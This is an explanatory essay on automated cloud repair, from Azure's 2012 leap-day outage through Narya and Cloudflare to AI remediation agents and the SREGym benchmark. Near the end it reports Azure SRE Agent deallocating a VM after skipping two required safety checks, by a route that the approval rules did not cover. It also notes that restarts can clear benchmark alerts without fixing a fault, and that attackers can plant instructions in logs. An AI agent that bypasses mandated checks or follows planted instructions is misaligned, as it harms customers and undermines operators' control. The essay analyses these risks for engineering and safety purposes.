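Microsoft also offers a version of Service Fabric in which it manages the cluster for the customer. In this version, Microsoft waits until a server has been down for 24 hours, a period it says it may adjust, and then reboots the VM on which the server runs. If that does not help, it redeploys the VM, then stops it, releases its resources and starts it again, and finally reimages it.

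With a 24-hour wait, a server that went down at the start of leap day 2012 would have had its first reboot just as the day ended, when the date error had passed and retrying could work again. However, a customer whose server has an ordinary fault, which a reboot would fix in minutes, also has to go without it for a day.

The managed service's steps and the sample rule are both based on the history of a single machine. Neither includes a condition about how many other machines have the same symptom.

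### When removing full servers fills the rest

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in Azure Storage where decisions about single machines brought down a large part of the service. The paper does not give the date of the failure or the number of servers. Azure Storage keeps customers' data on data servers, and a storage manager assigns new data to them.

1. One data server runs very short of capacity, but a bug in its reporting hides this from the storage manager.
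2. The storage manager keeps sending it data, and the server crashes and reboots.
3. The reboot does not create any space. The manager sends more data, and the server crashes again.
4. A failure detector notices the repeated reboots, concludes that the server is beyond repair and takes it out of service.
5. The other servers now have less space between them. More of them run short, crash and leave service in the same way.

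Suppose that 100 servers are each 90 per cent full and the service has to keep all its data. Removing five servers leaves the other 95 about 95 per cent full, and removing ten leaves the rest with no free space. A useful cap on removals would have to be well below ten. The same service at 50 per cent full could lose 40 servers and still have room, so the right limit depends on spare capacity as well as on the number of failures.

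Isard had warned of this kind of loop in Autopilot ten years earlier. In Azure Storage, escalating from a reboot to the stronger remedy made the loop worse, because a reboot returned the server to use while the stronger remedy removed space that other servers needed. A flaw in how the service copied data also contributed, though the researchers do not explain it.

Customers' VMs began to get errors when reading and writing their disks, which Azure keeps in Storage, some time before the storage system detected anything wrong. Huang and colleagues call this a gray failure, meaning that at least one application detects that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitoring reports that it is healthy.

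Another example from the paper closely resembles the faulty test of 29 February 2012. A VM has lost its network connection, perhaps because of a driver bug. It can still exchange messages with the host agent on the same server, which forwards its heartbeats to the central manager. The manager therefore counts the VM as healthy, and nothing happens until a customer complains. Engineers had approved a repair package based on such heartbeats in 2012, and the same gap in monitoring was still causing incidents five years later.

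The researchers recommend monitoring more than heartbeats, such as a VM's network traffic, and sending test messages between servers to imitate what applications do. Too many test messages can burden a system that is already performing poorly. They also recommend combining reports from many machines. Azure's engineers had matched disk errors in VMs with maps of the clusters and network, and often traced the errors to an overloaded storage system or a network switch that had rebooted unexpectedly. From one VM, such a fault can look like a problem with the VM itself.

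Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. This is an informed impression from their experience at Azure, and they give no count. A single storage case is also not enough to estimate how often removing servers makes a failure worse.

### Narya, which tests repairs against each other

Repair software usually has to act before anyone knows the cause of a fault. *Deoxys*, a paper on repairs in large clouds, notes that finding a root cause can take hours or days, which is too long to leave customers waiting. Engineers have therefore relied on fixed rules that match a symptom with a repair. But Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* that if every server with a certain symptom gets the same repair, nobody finds out what another repair would have done.

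The Narya system predicts which of Azure's servers are about to fail and runs trials to find the best response. An incident from before such predictions led to action shows the intended benefit. Software gave a server a 0.7 probability of failing. Nobody acted, and 31 hours later the server crashed with 17 VMs on it. The controller retried, marked the server as unhealthy, attempted a restart and then recreated the VMs elsewhere, 74 minutes after the crash. A later diagnosis pointed to a disk.

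Narya predicts failures in two ways. Engineers have written 51 rules, such as one that marks a server if its processor reports an internal error twice within 30 days. A machine-learning model also uses combinations of signals to predict failures within the next seven days, with a median warning of 2.44 days.

About 79 per cent of the servers that Narya marks have the suspected fault, and it catches about half of the failures it is meant to predict. Roughly one marked server in five therefore gets a repair it may not need, so the choice of repair matters.

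Narya can choose from these basic actions and some fixed combinations of them:

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| No action | Leaves the server alone, as a basis for comparison |
| Avoid | Places new VMs on other servers where possible |
| Mark unallocatable | Blocks new VMs from the server, by default for seven days |
| Live migration | Moves running VMs to another server with only a brief pause |
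| Soft reboot | Restarts the server's operating system while preserving its VMs |
| Service healing | Disconnects the VMs and recreates them on healthy servers |
| Human Investigate | Shuts the server down and sends it for diagnosis |

Service healing and the Human Investigate state were still in use eight years after the leap-day outage, but by then there were less disruptive alternatives such as live migration, which copies a VM's memory to the new server while the VM keeps running. A VM moved this way does not restart, so it presumably would not have needed a new transfer certificate on leap day. Live migration does not work for every VM, and it can fail if the old server is already unhealthy.

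#### How the trials work

For each type of predicted failure, Narya first assigns the marked servers at random to different repairs. It then counts the VM interruptions that follow, mostly reboots and lost heartbeats. A server marked again during a trial gets the same repair, because its earlier treatment might otherwise distort the comparison. Once one repair has caused significantly fewer interruptions than the others, Narya uses it for all servers with that type of predicted failure.

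Levy and colleagues express the results as an annual interruption rate:

rate = interruptions ÷ total days of VM operation × 365 × 100

For example, if 10,000 VMs run for 30 days with 100 interruptions, the rate is about 12 interruptions a year for every 100 VMs. The researchers prefer this measure to availability because long outages had become rare in Azure, and even a short interruption can end an online game or force a database through a slow recovery.

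When Narya evaluates a repair, it counts interruptions on both the original server and the server that receives the moved VMs. In 2012, such a measure would have included the failures that service healing caused on other servers.

The random trials are slow. Those that reached a result took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5, and during that time many servers got the worse repair. Levy and colleagues therefore added a second method, Thompson sampling, which shifts gradually towards whatever seems to work best:

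P(choose repair *a*) = P(*a* causes the fewest interruptions, given the results so far)

If the results give one repair an 80 per cent chance of being the best, Narya uses it for about 80 per cent of the servers. It still tries the others occasionally and gives older results less weight, because the best repair can change when Microsoft updates its hardware or software.

#### What Narya achieved

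Narya went into service in June 2019 and had run for 15 months when the paper appeared. Levy and colleagues estimate that in March 2020 it reduced VM interruptions by 26 per cent compared with the old fixed rules. Always choosing the best repair would have reduced them by 35 per cent. Both percentages cover only interruptions from the hardware-related failures that Narya handles. They also depend on an estimate of what the old rules would have done, though the random assignment makes that estimate fairly trustworthy.

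The individual trials show that experienced engineers often guess wrong. For one storage error, the old rule eventually removed a server's remaining VMs by force and sent it for diagnosis. Returning the server to normal use after a week instead halved the interruptions from that error. For a disk-controller error, the engineers expected a soft reboot to help. Narya tried it on 51 servers, and it failed every time because the servers did not pass the checks required before a soft reboot. For a third problem, it seemed slightly better at first to do nothing than to move the VMs. Some weeks later, moving them was clearly better, and the researchers never found out what had changed.

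These trials are better evidence of how often repairs do harm than a selection of outages is. But they compare repairs for a server that may be about to fail, so they do not measure how often a repair worsens an outage that has already begun.

A new date error would be outside Narya's scope, which was limited to faults in hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into devices). Narya also learns too slowly to help with such an error, because it tracks the effects of a repair for at least ten days and the 2012 leap-day error lasted only one.

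The system has simpler protections against faster mistakes. It limits how many servers in a cluster one rule can block at once from receiving new VMs, and engineers can limit the rate of particular repairs to prevent cascading failures. Separate software looks for rules that suddenly mark unusually many servers. In the summer of 2020, a firmware update caused one rule to do this, and many of the marked servers were healthy. The software detected the problem, so engineers could pause and correct the rule. Levy and colleagues still want some human involvement, partly because a count of interruptions does not capture everything that customers complain about.

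Microsoft has since built a successor called AFPD, which combines prediction and repair and has been in operation since 2024 (*Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*). By the company's own figures, it cut reboots by a further 36 per cent or more.

Azure's 2012 threshold, Kubernetes and Narya all take account of other machines, but at different points:

| System | What leads it to act on a server | What it counts across servers |
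|---|---|---|
| Azure service healing, 2012 | Signs that the server has failed | Servers in the Human Investigate state, up to the cluster threshold |
| Kubernetes | Missing heartbeats from the server | The share of unhealthy servers in each zone |
| Service Fabric's ladders | The server's time out of service or its repeated errors | Nothing in the steps and sample rule above |
| Azure Storage in the gray-failure case | Repeated reboots of the server | Nothing that Huang and colleagues mention |
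| Narya | A prediction that the server will fail | Servers that one rule has blocked in a cluster, and sudden rises in the number marked |

### The Azure Storage outage of November 2014

These limits do not apply to changes that engineers order. Two and a half years after the blast update of 2012, another unstaged change disrupted Azure, this time without an emergency to explain why it was rushed.

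Microsoft's *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas* describes the usual procedure for releasing new software or changing settings. Engineers try a change in a test environment, then in a pre-production environment with realistic workloads, and then on a small part of the live service. They then extend the change in steps, choosing locations so that a new fault can affect only one region in each pair.

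The change was meant to reduce the processor load on the front ends of Table storage, which holds structured records. Engineers installed the new code everywhere but left it switched off, then turned it on for part of the live service. During several weeks there, it improved performance and solved some problems customers had reported.

On 18 November (Pacific time) the engineer in charge turned it on across the rest of the service in one step. The engineer considered the risk low after such a long trial, and the software did not enforce the rule about small steps. The engineer also mistakenly turned the code on for Blob storage, where nobody had tested it. Blob storage holds files, including the virtual disks of VMs. A bug sent some of the Blob front ends into an endless loop, and they stopped answering requests.

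Engineers received alarms within minutes and reversed the change worldwide within half an hour. This protected the front ends that were still working. Those already in the loop could not accept the reversal, so engineers had to restart them. Most affected customers had recovered after about five hours, and Storage had fully recovered after ten. Automatic recovery then restarted almost every VM that had lost its disk, although repairs to the last few continued until 21 November.

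Both tests left out the part that failed, although the 2014 test, which ran for several weeks on live servers, looks far more careful than the single-server test of 2012. The 2012 test omitted the VMs' network connection, and the 2014 test omitted Blob storage. A longer trial of Table storage would not have helped, but making the actual change on a small scale first would have, because it would have included the mistake about Blob storage.

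There was also much less reason to hurry in 2014, because a slower rollout would only have delayed a performance improvement. At 2:47 AM on leap day in 2012, some customers had been waiting for hours for VMs that could not start.

Microsoft concluded that its guidelines had been clear but that its tools "relied on human decisions and protocol". It changed the tools so that the deployment system itself enforces testing and small steps. The new rule covers "standard updates", so it is unclear what happens in an emergency like the one in 2012.

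### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, it was protecting its customers against a serious weakness in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To recognise attacks that exploited this weakness, the filter had to hold more of each request in memory, so engineers began raising the limit from 128 KB to 1 MB.

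Cloudflare's engineers rolled out this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger limit. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and they did not need it at the time, so they turned it off. They did this through a different system, which sends settings to every server in the network within seconds and has no gradual mode.

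To turn the tool off, the engineers used a "killswitch", which makes the servers skip a rule that is causing trouble. They had used it often, and they followed the written procedure. But this rule was a type that runs another set of rules, and nobody had ever used the killswitch on that type. Servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule correctly, but the program then looked for the rule's results and failed because there were none. The error had been in the code for years.

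From 8:47 to 9:12 AM UTC, websites that used the older software and a common set of protections returned only error messages. They accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Automatic alarms went off at 8:50 AM, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later.

As on leap day, the main repair was rolled out in stages, and a smaller change made alongside it caused the damage. In both cases the fault was in something that seemed incidental to the problem: a networking plugin in 2012 and a testing tool in 2025.

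| | Azure, 29 February 2012 | Azure Storage, November 2014 | Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | To repair seven clusters during an outage | To improve performance | To clear the way for a security measure |
| Grounds for confidence | A test on one server | Several weeks on part of the live service | Earlier uses of the same killswitch |
| What these did not cover | The VMs' network connections | Blob storage | A rule that runs other rules |
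| First sign of trouble | After about eight minutes | Within minutes | After three minutes |
| Recovery | About five hours for most servers | About five hours for most customers | 25 minutes |

These faults showed quickly, which weakens the argument that an emergency leaves no time for staging. A 15-minute first stage would probably have exposed the fault in each case, provided somebody was watching customers' traffic. The leap-day date error took much longer to show, because a host agent needed 75 minutes to report a server as faulty. How long a stage should last therefore depends on how quickly the fault would become visible.

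### Rules for people and rules for software

Mark Russinovich, whose 2011 slides describe Azure's repair rules, has concluded that steps left to human policy create opportunities for failure. The Azure Storage outage of 2014 supports him: an engineer had a plausible reason to ignore a good rule, and the software allowed it. A system that makes it impossible to skip a stage protects against this, however tired or confident the engineer is.

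The gray-failure case is a problem for his view, because preventing departures from a rule is an advantage only if the rule is sound. Software following its rules rebooted the full data servers and took them out of service without any person deciding to, which left the remaining servers with too little space. An operator who saw several servers fail in the same way might at least have questioned whether to remove another.

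In Cloudflare's outage, engineers followed the procedure, but the procedure relied on a system that did not release changes in stages. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, the company admitted that it had treated software and settings differently. It released new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically restored the old version if something went wrong. Changes to settings went everywhere in seconds, a speed that Cloudflare now considers "rarely necessary".

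Cloudflare reported in a 2026 follow-up that internal changes to settings now also go out in stages "in most cases", with automatic monitoring and reversal. This is a stronger remedy than telling engineers to be careful, and it covers the kind of switch that caused the December outage. Some changes can still reach the whole network at once.

Cloudflare also had to make emergency work easier. Its security checks had blocked engineers from tools they needed during the outages, and only a handful of people could bypass the checks. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. Faster access shortens an outage when the engineers have the right repair, but it also lets more people make a hurried change. The emergency routes therefore need their own stages and checks so that they don't become another way to skip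 the usual ones.

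## AI agents that repair cloud services, and how well they do it

A remediation agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that diagnoses faults in running services and acts to repair them. It works out its steps during the incident, which gives it more freedom than Azure's fabric controller, Kubernetes and Narya, whose possible repairs were decided in advance by engineers.

The language model only produces text. A separate program sends it the alert and a list of tools, such as a log search or a command that restarts a service. When the model's reply contains a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit.

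### A memory alert at 3:47 AM

Microsoft sells a remediation agent called Azure SRE Agent. The letters stand for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. In its guide to the agent's repairs, Microsoft gives an example of an incident at night:

1. At 3:47 AM an alerting service reports that a web application is using too much memory. The agent acknowledges the alert.
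2. The agent queries the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed to 94 per cent over about two hours.
3. It checks the deployment history and finds no recent change to the application.
4. It searches its records of past incidents and finds that a restart solved a similar problem in January.
5. It proposes a restart. Depending on its settings, it waits for approval or goes ahead.
6. After the restart it checks the memory again, finds 42 per cent and marks the incident as resolved.

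Under Azure's rule, three timeouts alone always led to a diagnosis of bad hardware. An AI agent can gather more evidence before it acts, and may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another.

The example also shows that the last step can be weak. Memory use falls after almost any restart, whatever the cause of the problem. If the application has a memory leak, use will start to climb again, and last time it took about two hours to reach a worrying level. A check a few minutes after the restart cannot show whether the restart fixed the problem or only delayed it. The January incident suggests that it only delayed it, since the problem came back.

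An agent that chooses its own actions is also less predictable than a fixed rule. The same model can take different steps to repair the same fault, so one successful repair is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### What Azure SRE Agent may do alone

Azure SRE Agent starts with read-only permission. Before it can repair anything, a customer must give it permission to change particular resources, and it can then run almost any Azure command on them. Microsoft always blocks a few commands, so the agent cannot delete anything or use the service that stores passwords and keys. It also cannot modify resources that the customer has locked as read-only.

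Within those limits, the customer chooses how much approval the agent needs. In Review mode, it investigates alone and then waits for an administrator to approve each change to the infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Even in Review mode, it can send emails and post chat messages without approval.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents that affect a live service. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode only for the patterns that staff always approve. But new incident response plans start in Autonomous mode, so customers who want Review have to select it. Customers can also set allow, ask or deny rules for individual tools.

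Microsoft is less clear about when the agent hands over to a person. *Automate Incident Response* describes a process in which the agent tests its hypotheses and then "resolves or escalates", but Microsoft gives no number of failed repairs, time limit or level of doubt at which the agent has to escalate. An agent that lacks permission for a change asks a user for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode, but this depends on its access rights, not on how the repair is going.

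The agent can pass work to sub-agents, which cannot pause to ask a person for approval. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, the software therefore blocks a sub-agent's command if a rule requires approval before it runs. If the rule applies only after the command has run, the software withholds the result from the sub-agent and tells it to try another approach. If the command was a repair, the sub-agent might then make a second change without having seen what the first did.

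### What AWS DevOps Agent may do alone

AWS sells a similar product, AWS DevOps Agent, but has been slower to let it make changes. The agent became generally available on 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*. At first it could investigate and recommend repairs but not carry them out. It could create only tickets and support cases, a restriction that AWS presented as protection against malicious instructions hidden in logs and other data.

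Since 25 August 2026, operators have been able to tell the agent to carry out a repair, which AWS calls a directed action, according to its *What's new* page. Read-only actions are available from the start, but customers must enable those that create or modify resources. *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, AWS's ready-made set of permissions for this purpose, describes the changes as "operator-approved".

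Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new feature three days later and quotes AWS's rules for it. An operator has to approve every change individually, and only operations on a list kept by AWS can be approved. The agent then receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation. It refuses deletions even if the customer has given it permission for them and an operator approves. AWS wants people to make deletions themselves, with their own credentials.

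Takayama tested the agent on two faults from a demonstration kit. He first removed a firewall rule, so an application could not reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a repair plan, but it could not restore the rule because that operation was not on AWS's list. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, added the route and restored the connection. Two prepared faults are little evidence of how often the agent succeeds, but the first shows that a person may still need to carry out a correct plan.

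AWS DevOps Agent also compares incidents, which Azure's host agents could not do in 2012. When a new alert arrives, the agent looks for related active investigations, usually from the past 20 minutes, and considers their components, region and timing. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, it can then link the alert to an existing investigation instead of starting another. On leap day, this would have worked well for the clusters that were being updated, where many servers failed at 5:15 PM. It would have worked less well elsewhere, because each wave of failures came 75 minutes after the last and would probably have fallen outside the window.

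The operator has to notice when the agent needs help and choose "Ask for human support". This sends the agent's investigation log to AWS's support engineers, so nobody has to explain the problem again. Customers on the basic support plan cannot use this option.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do without approval | Investigate; in Autonomous mode, also make repairs | Investigate and carry out read-only actions |
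| What needs approval | In Review mode, each change to the infrastructure | Every change |
| What it refuses | Deletions, commands for stored passwords and keys, changes to locked resources | Deletions, some changes to permissions, and operations that are not on AWS's list |
| How it hands over | It escalates, but Microsoft gives no rule for when | An operator opens a support case |

### Ninety faults in a running system

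Neither company's documentation gives a success rate. Researchers measure success rates by introducing faults into a running test system and letting agents try to repair them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) contains 90 such problems. It runs applications such as a social network and a hotel-booking site on Kubernetes, with simulated users, and introduces faults ranging from a wrong network port to disk read errors.

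An agent had 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and repair the system. Another program then checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy, using measures such as the share of users' requests that succeeded.

Grading the diagnosis was harder because a correct answer can take many forms. A language model answered nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, grouped under location, nature and extent of the fault:

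score = (share of yes for location + share for nature + share for extent) ÷ 3

The pass mark was 7/9. A diagnosis that missed one of the three parts completely could score at most 6/9, so it failed. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

The researchers tested Stratus, a research system built for such repairs, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times, for a total of 270 runs. The researchers then repeated the test, adding two harmless random disturbances every five minutes as distractions.

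| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run | Successful repair, with distractions | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 41.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |

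Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the most systems, but it beat Claude Code by only eight runs out of 270, which is too few to rank them. The distractions showed a clearer difference, lowering Stratus's success rate by 17 percentage points without lowering Claude Code's. Both agents used the same model, so the software around the model evidently matters too.

Every agent got worse at diagnosis when harmless disturbances were present. Clark and colleagues read through the agents' steps and found that each one pursued the first plausible anomaly it saw. In several cases, an agent had already found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was investigating.

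The scores do not measure harm. A repair that broke another part of the system would probably count as a failure, just like one that changed nothing. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 58 of the 270 runs without distractions, and readers cannot tell from the published success rates how many of those runs left the system worse off. This is a serious gap for a company deciding whether to let an agent act alone. On 29 February 2012, a failed repair to servers that still had working VMs caused the main damage.

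The time limit also excludes slow faults. In 2012, a host agent needed 25 minutes to detect that a VM had not started, so a repair agent with a 30-minute limit could have seen the result of little more than one restart.

### Old problems and new ones

Clark and colleagues took 34 of their problems from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 resemble these, and 13 involve types of failure that the earlier benchmarks lack. Without distractions, the three stronger combinations did as follows:

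| Agent and model | Repaired, 34 older problems | Repaired, 13 new types | Diagnosed and repaired, 34 older problems | Diagnosed and repaired, 13 new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 15.4% |

The older problems mostly involve a single fault in an application. A program that keeps restarting Kubernetes pods can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect, because the restarts clear the alert. In both older benchmarks, an agent could also find and switch off the software that was causing the fault. SREGym hides that software and checks the system itself instead of its alerts.

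One of the new problems involves errors from a failing disk. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22, against a pass mark of about 0.78. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk. Azure's repair software made the reverse mistake in 2012, when it treated a software bug as a hardware fault.

Another problem imitates a retry storm. The researchers set the hotel-booking site to give up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30 times. They sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded the processors. Requests then timed out together, and the retries kept the site overloaded after the processors had recovered. On problems of this type, agents usually found the cause inside the application, but no agent identified both parts of the loop. Guo and colleagues wanted recovery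 software to detect this kind of feedback in 2013.

SREGym also covers failures in which several components stop working because of one shared cause, as they did on leap day. Clark and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for these failures in their main results. Chance has a large effect on results for the new problems because there are only 13. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis and repair on these 13 rose from 28.2 to 48.7 per cent when the researchers added distractions, which are very unlikely to have helped.

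### Repairs that work despite a wrong diagnosis

An agent can repair a system without understanding what was wrong with it. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 89.2 per cent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 61.5 per cent after a wrong one. Since 61.5 per cent of its diagnoses were also correct, its overall rate of repair is

0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615 ≈ 0.785

The second product, about 0.237, is the share of all runs in which the agent fixed the fault after a wrong diagnosis. These runs make up three in ten of its successful repairs, compared with two in ten for Claude Code.

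Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. Sometimes the agent matches a familiar symptom with a remedy that happens to work. At other times it detects that the fault persists after a repair, forms a new hypothesis and tries again, as a good engineer would. Matching symptoms to remedies works much like an Erlang supervisor's restarts, and Gray explained why such restarts often succeed.

Claude Code and Codex still rely heavily on restarts. Commands of the type used to restart applications made up 29 to 40 per cent of the changes they ordered. Before making any change, though, the agents ran an average of 19 to 28 commands that only read information, a stage that a fixed rule doesn't have.

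A lucky repair can cause trouble later if the agent keeps a record of it. Microsoft advertises that Azure SRE Agent stores fixes that worked and looks them up when similar incidents occur. If a restart clears an alert for the wrong reason, the agent may record it as a proven remedy, which will make the next incident seem better understood than it is. AWS has tried to address the opposite case, in which an investigation fails. Since September 2026, when an operator corrects a failed investigation, its agent stores the lesson for future alarms of the same type.

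### Stratus and the option to undo

Several of the researchers behind SREGym had already built Stratus, which they presented in 2025. It divides the work among specialised agents that detect a failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if it does not work. Clark and colleagues attribute its high repair rate to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again.

Stratus's designers call their safety condition transactional no-regression. In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Stratus treats a group of repair commands in the same way. Let *h* measure how unhealthy the system is, with higher values for worse conditions. The repair may stand only if

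*h*(after) ≤ *h*(before)

If the system is worse after the commands run, the undo agent reverses them. The system may get worse during a repair, but it should not stay worse.

In an invented example, 10 per cent of requests to a website are failing. The agent changes a network port, and failures rise to 40 per cent. It restores the old port, failures return to 10 per cent, and it can then try another repair from the original starting point. Without the undo, the next repair would have to deal with both the original fault and the wrong port. Azure's engineers faced a similar problem in 2012, when repeated version changes left servers in corrupted states that people had to repair by hand.

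If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and a failed attempt leaves no trace, the probability of success within *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success (*p* = 0.4), the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 78 per cent after three attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often are not, because an agent with a wrong diagnosis may try three remedies for the wrong fault. Restarting does not fix a fault like the leap-day error, so *p* is zero in that case.

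The SREGym results do not show how much the ability to undo changes helps Stratus. Clark and colleagues describe an undo mechanism only in Stratus, yet Claude Code, using the same model, repaired nearly as many systems and did better under distraction. A direct test would compare Stratus with a version that cannot undo its changes.

The condition also depends on what *h* includes. A measure based on heartbeats would have let the faulty leap-day repair package stand, while one that included users' requests would have detected the missing network connection. Slow damage is harder to detect because it may appear after the comparison.

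Many real actions have no complete undo. An agent can restore an old setting if it recorded the value, which suits a large part of Stratus's changes because they are edits to Kubernetes settings. It cannot bring back deleted data that nobody copied, recall an email or recover what a program held in memory before a restart. Azure's service healing returned a VM's disks to their initial state, so moving the VM back would not have recovered what a customer had stored on them. Even a perfect undo cannot reverse the downtime customers have already had. Microsoft and AWS block deletions, the clearest case, but allow restarts and setting changes, which can also interrupt a service.

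### How often agents repeat themselves and when they stop

SREGym reports that, without distractions, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 1.88 repair attempts when its diagnosis was correct and 3.82 when it was wrong. The extra attempts did some good, since more than half of the runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a repair. On a live service, however, they would be changes based on a wrong diagnosis.

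An attempt in this count may differ from the one before it. No published figure seems to exist for how often remediation agents repeat exactly the same failed action.

Some agent frameworks have a rule against repetition. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, detects when an agent keeps repeating the same steps and stops it. Such a check can catch an agent that repeatedly restarts one service. It would be less likely to catch an agent that restarts a service, then restarts its VM, then moves the VM to another server, which is roughly what Azure's repair software did in 2012.

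No one appears to have measured whether repair agents ask for help at the right time, either. SREGym cannot measure this, because it requires an agent to submit a diagnosis and then a finished repair. An agent that stopped and asked for an engineer would fail, just like one that kept making changes until time ran out. An agent tuned to score well on such a test has no reason to ask for help.

The published rates show why the right moment to hand over is hard to define. Suppose Stratus were told whenever its diagnosis was wrong, and always handed over when that happened.

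| Share of all runs | Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stratus, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, so the agent hands over | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| Of these, runs it would have repaired anyway | 23.7% | 12.9% |
| Of these, runs it would have failed to repair | 14.8% | 46.7% |

With the stronger model, most of these calls would interrupt an agent that was going to succeed, while most would be justified with the weaker model, so the rule's usefulness could depend on the model. The table also counts every failed run equally, although one harmful repair can be worse than several unnecessary calls. In practice, the agent would have to judge for itself whether its diagnosis was wrong.

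### A VM switched off without its safety checks

Clark and colleagues mention outages at major services caused by AI-written code. A well-documented outage caused by an AI repair agent is harder to find. The closest case is an incident that Microsoft's engineers described in August 2026, in which Azure SRE Agent took a wrong action but caused no reported outage.

The agent was instructed to deallocate VMs (shut them down and release their share of the server) only after completing five safety checks. In one case, it had finished three checks when the logging service failed, and it could not complete the other two. It found a past case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, treated the new case as similar and deallocated the VM. The engineers said it should have stopped and escalated. The agent had permission to deallocate the VM, and it had reached the VM by a route that the approval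 rules did not cover.

Microsoft does not say whose VM it was, what ran on it or whether anybody noticed. The account comes from the company that sells the agent, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the mistake was or how often similar ones happen. It is still useful evidence because Microsoft had little to gain by inventing it. The agent got no result from two checks and proceeded as if the VM had passed them, much as Azure's host agent had drawn a conclusion from the lack of a response in 2012.

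In the same account, the engineers write that every change in production now needs human approval. Microsoft's documentation still lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which lets the agent act without asking. The engineers may be describing only the systems they run themselves. A customer who thought they were describing the product could leave the default in place, and the agent could then restart a production server without approval.

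## What the 2012 repair rules offer AI repair agents

Suppose every Azure server in 2012 had an AI repair agent instead of the host agent's fixed rule. Each repair agent can read logs, restart VMs, report its server as faulty and ask the fabric controller to move the server's VMs elsewhere. At 4:00 PM on 28 February, a new VM starts on one of these servers. Its guest agent fails to create a certificate and terminates.

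### Leap day with an agent on every server

If the guest agent logged an error message that the remediation agent can read, the message probably mentions a certificate with an impossible end date. A current language model would very likely recognise the mistake and could diagnose the fault within minutes. Microsoft's developers diagnosed it 2 hours and 38 minutes after it began. Microsoft does not say whether the guest agent kept such a log.

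An attacker can plant instructions in logs that a repair agent then follows when it reads them. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes that one agent read the logs while another, which never sees the raw text, plans the repair. This risk would have been small on leap day. The three-timeout rule applied only to VMs that had not yet run customer code, so their logs could hardly have contained customer text.

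Even with the right diagnosis, an agent could choose a bad repair, such as setting its server's clock forward by a day. The VM would start, but a wrong clock can break sign-ins and make other certificates fail. If the agents share a memory of successful repairs, the other 999 agents in the cluster could copy the change within minutes, which would amount to a blast update that no engineer had ordered. The agent would do better to stop restarting the VM and report the error.

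If the agent cannot open a log, it has the same problem as the host agent. It can tell only that a VM has not made contact, and it has to wait 25 minutes to find out whether a restart has helped. Without information about other servers, it could reasonably conclude that the hardware is broken, even if it notices that the older VMs still work.

The agents would not all choose the same steps, but this gives little protection when one bad choice can spread. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful repair, about ten will choose it. The probability that none does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

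### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

If 20 agents run on the same model and see the same symptom, they may all make the same mistake, so their 20 reports of broken hardware are not strong confirmation. The symptom itself is much better evidence. When 20 servers fail in the same way at the same time, that suggests a common cause, whatever the agents report.

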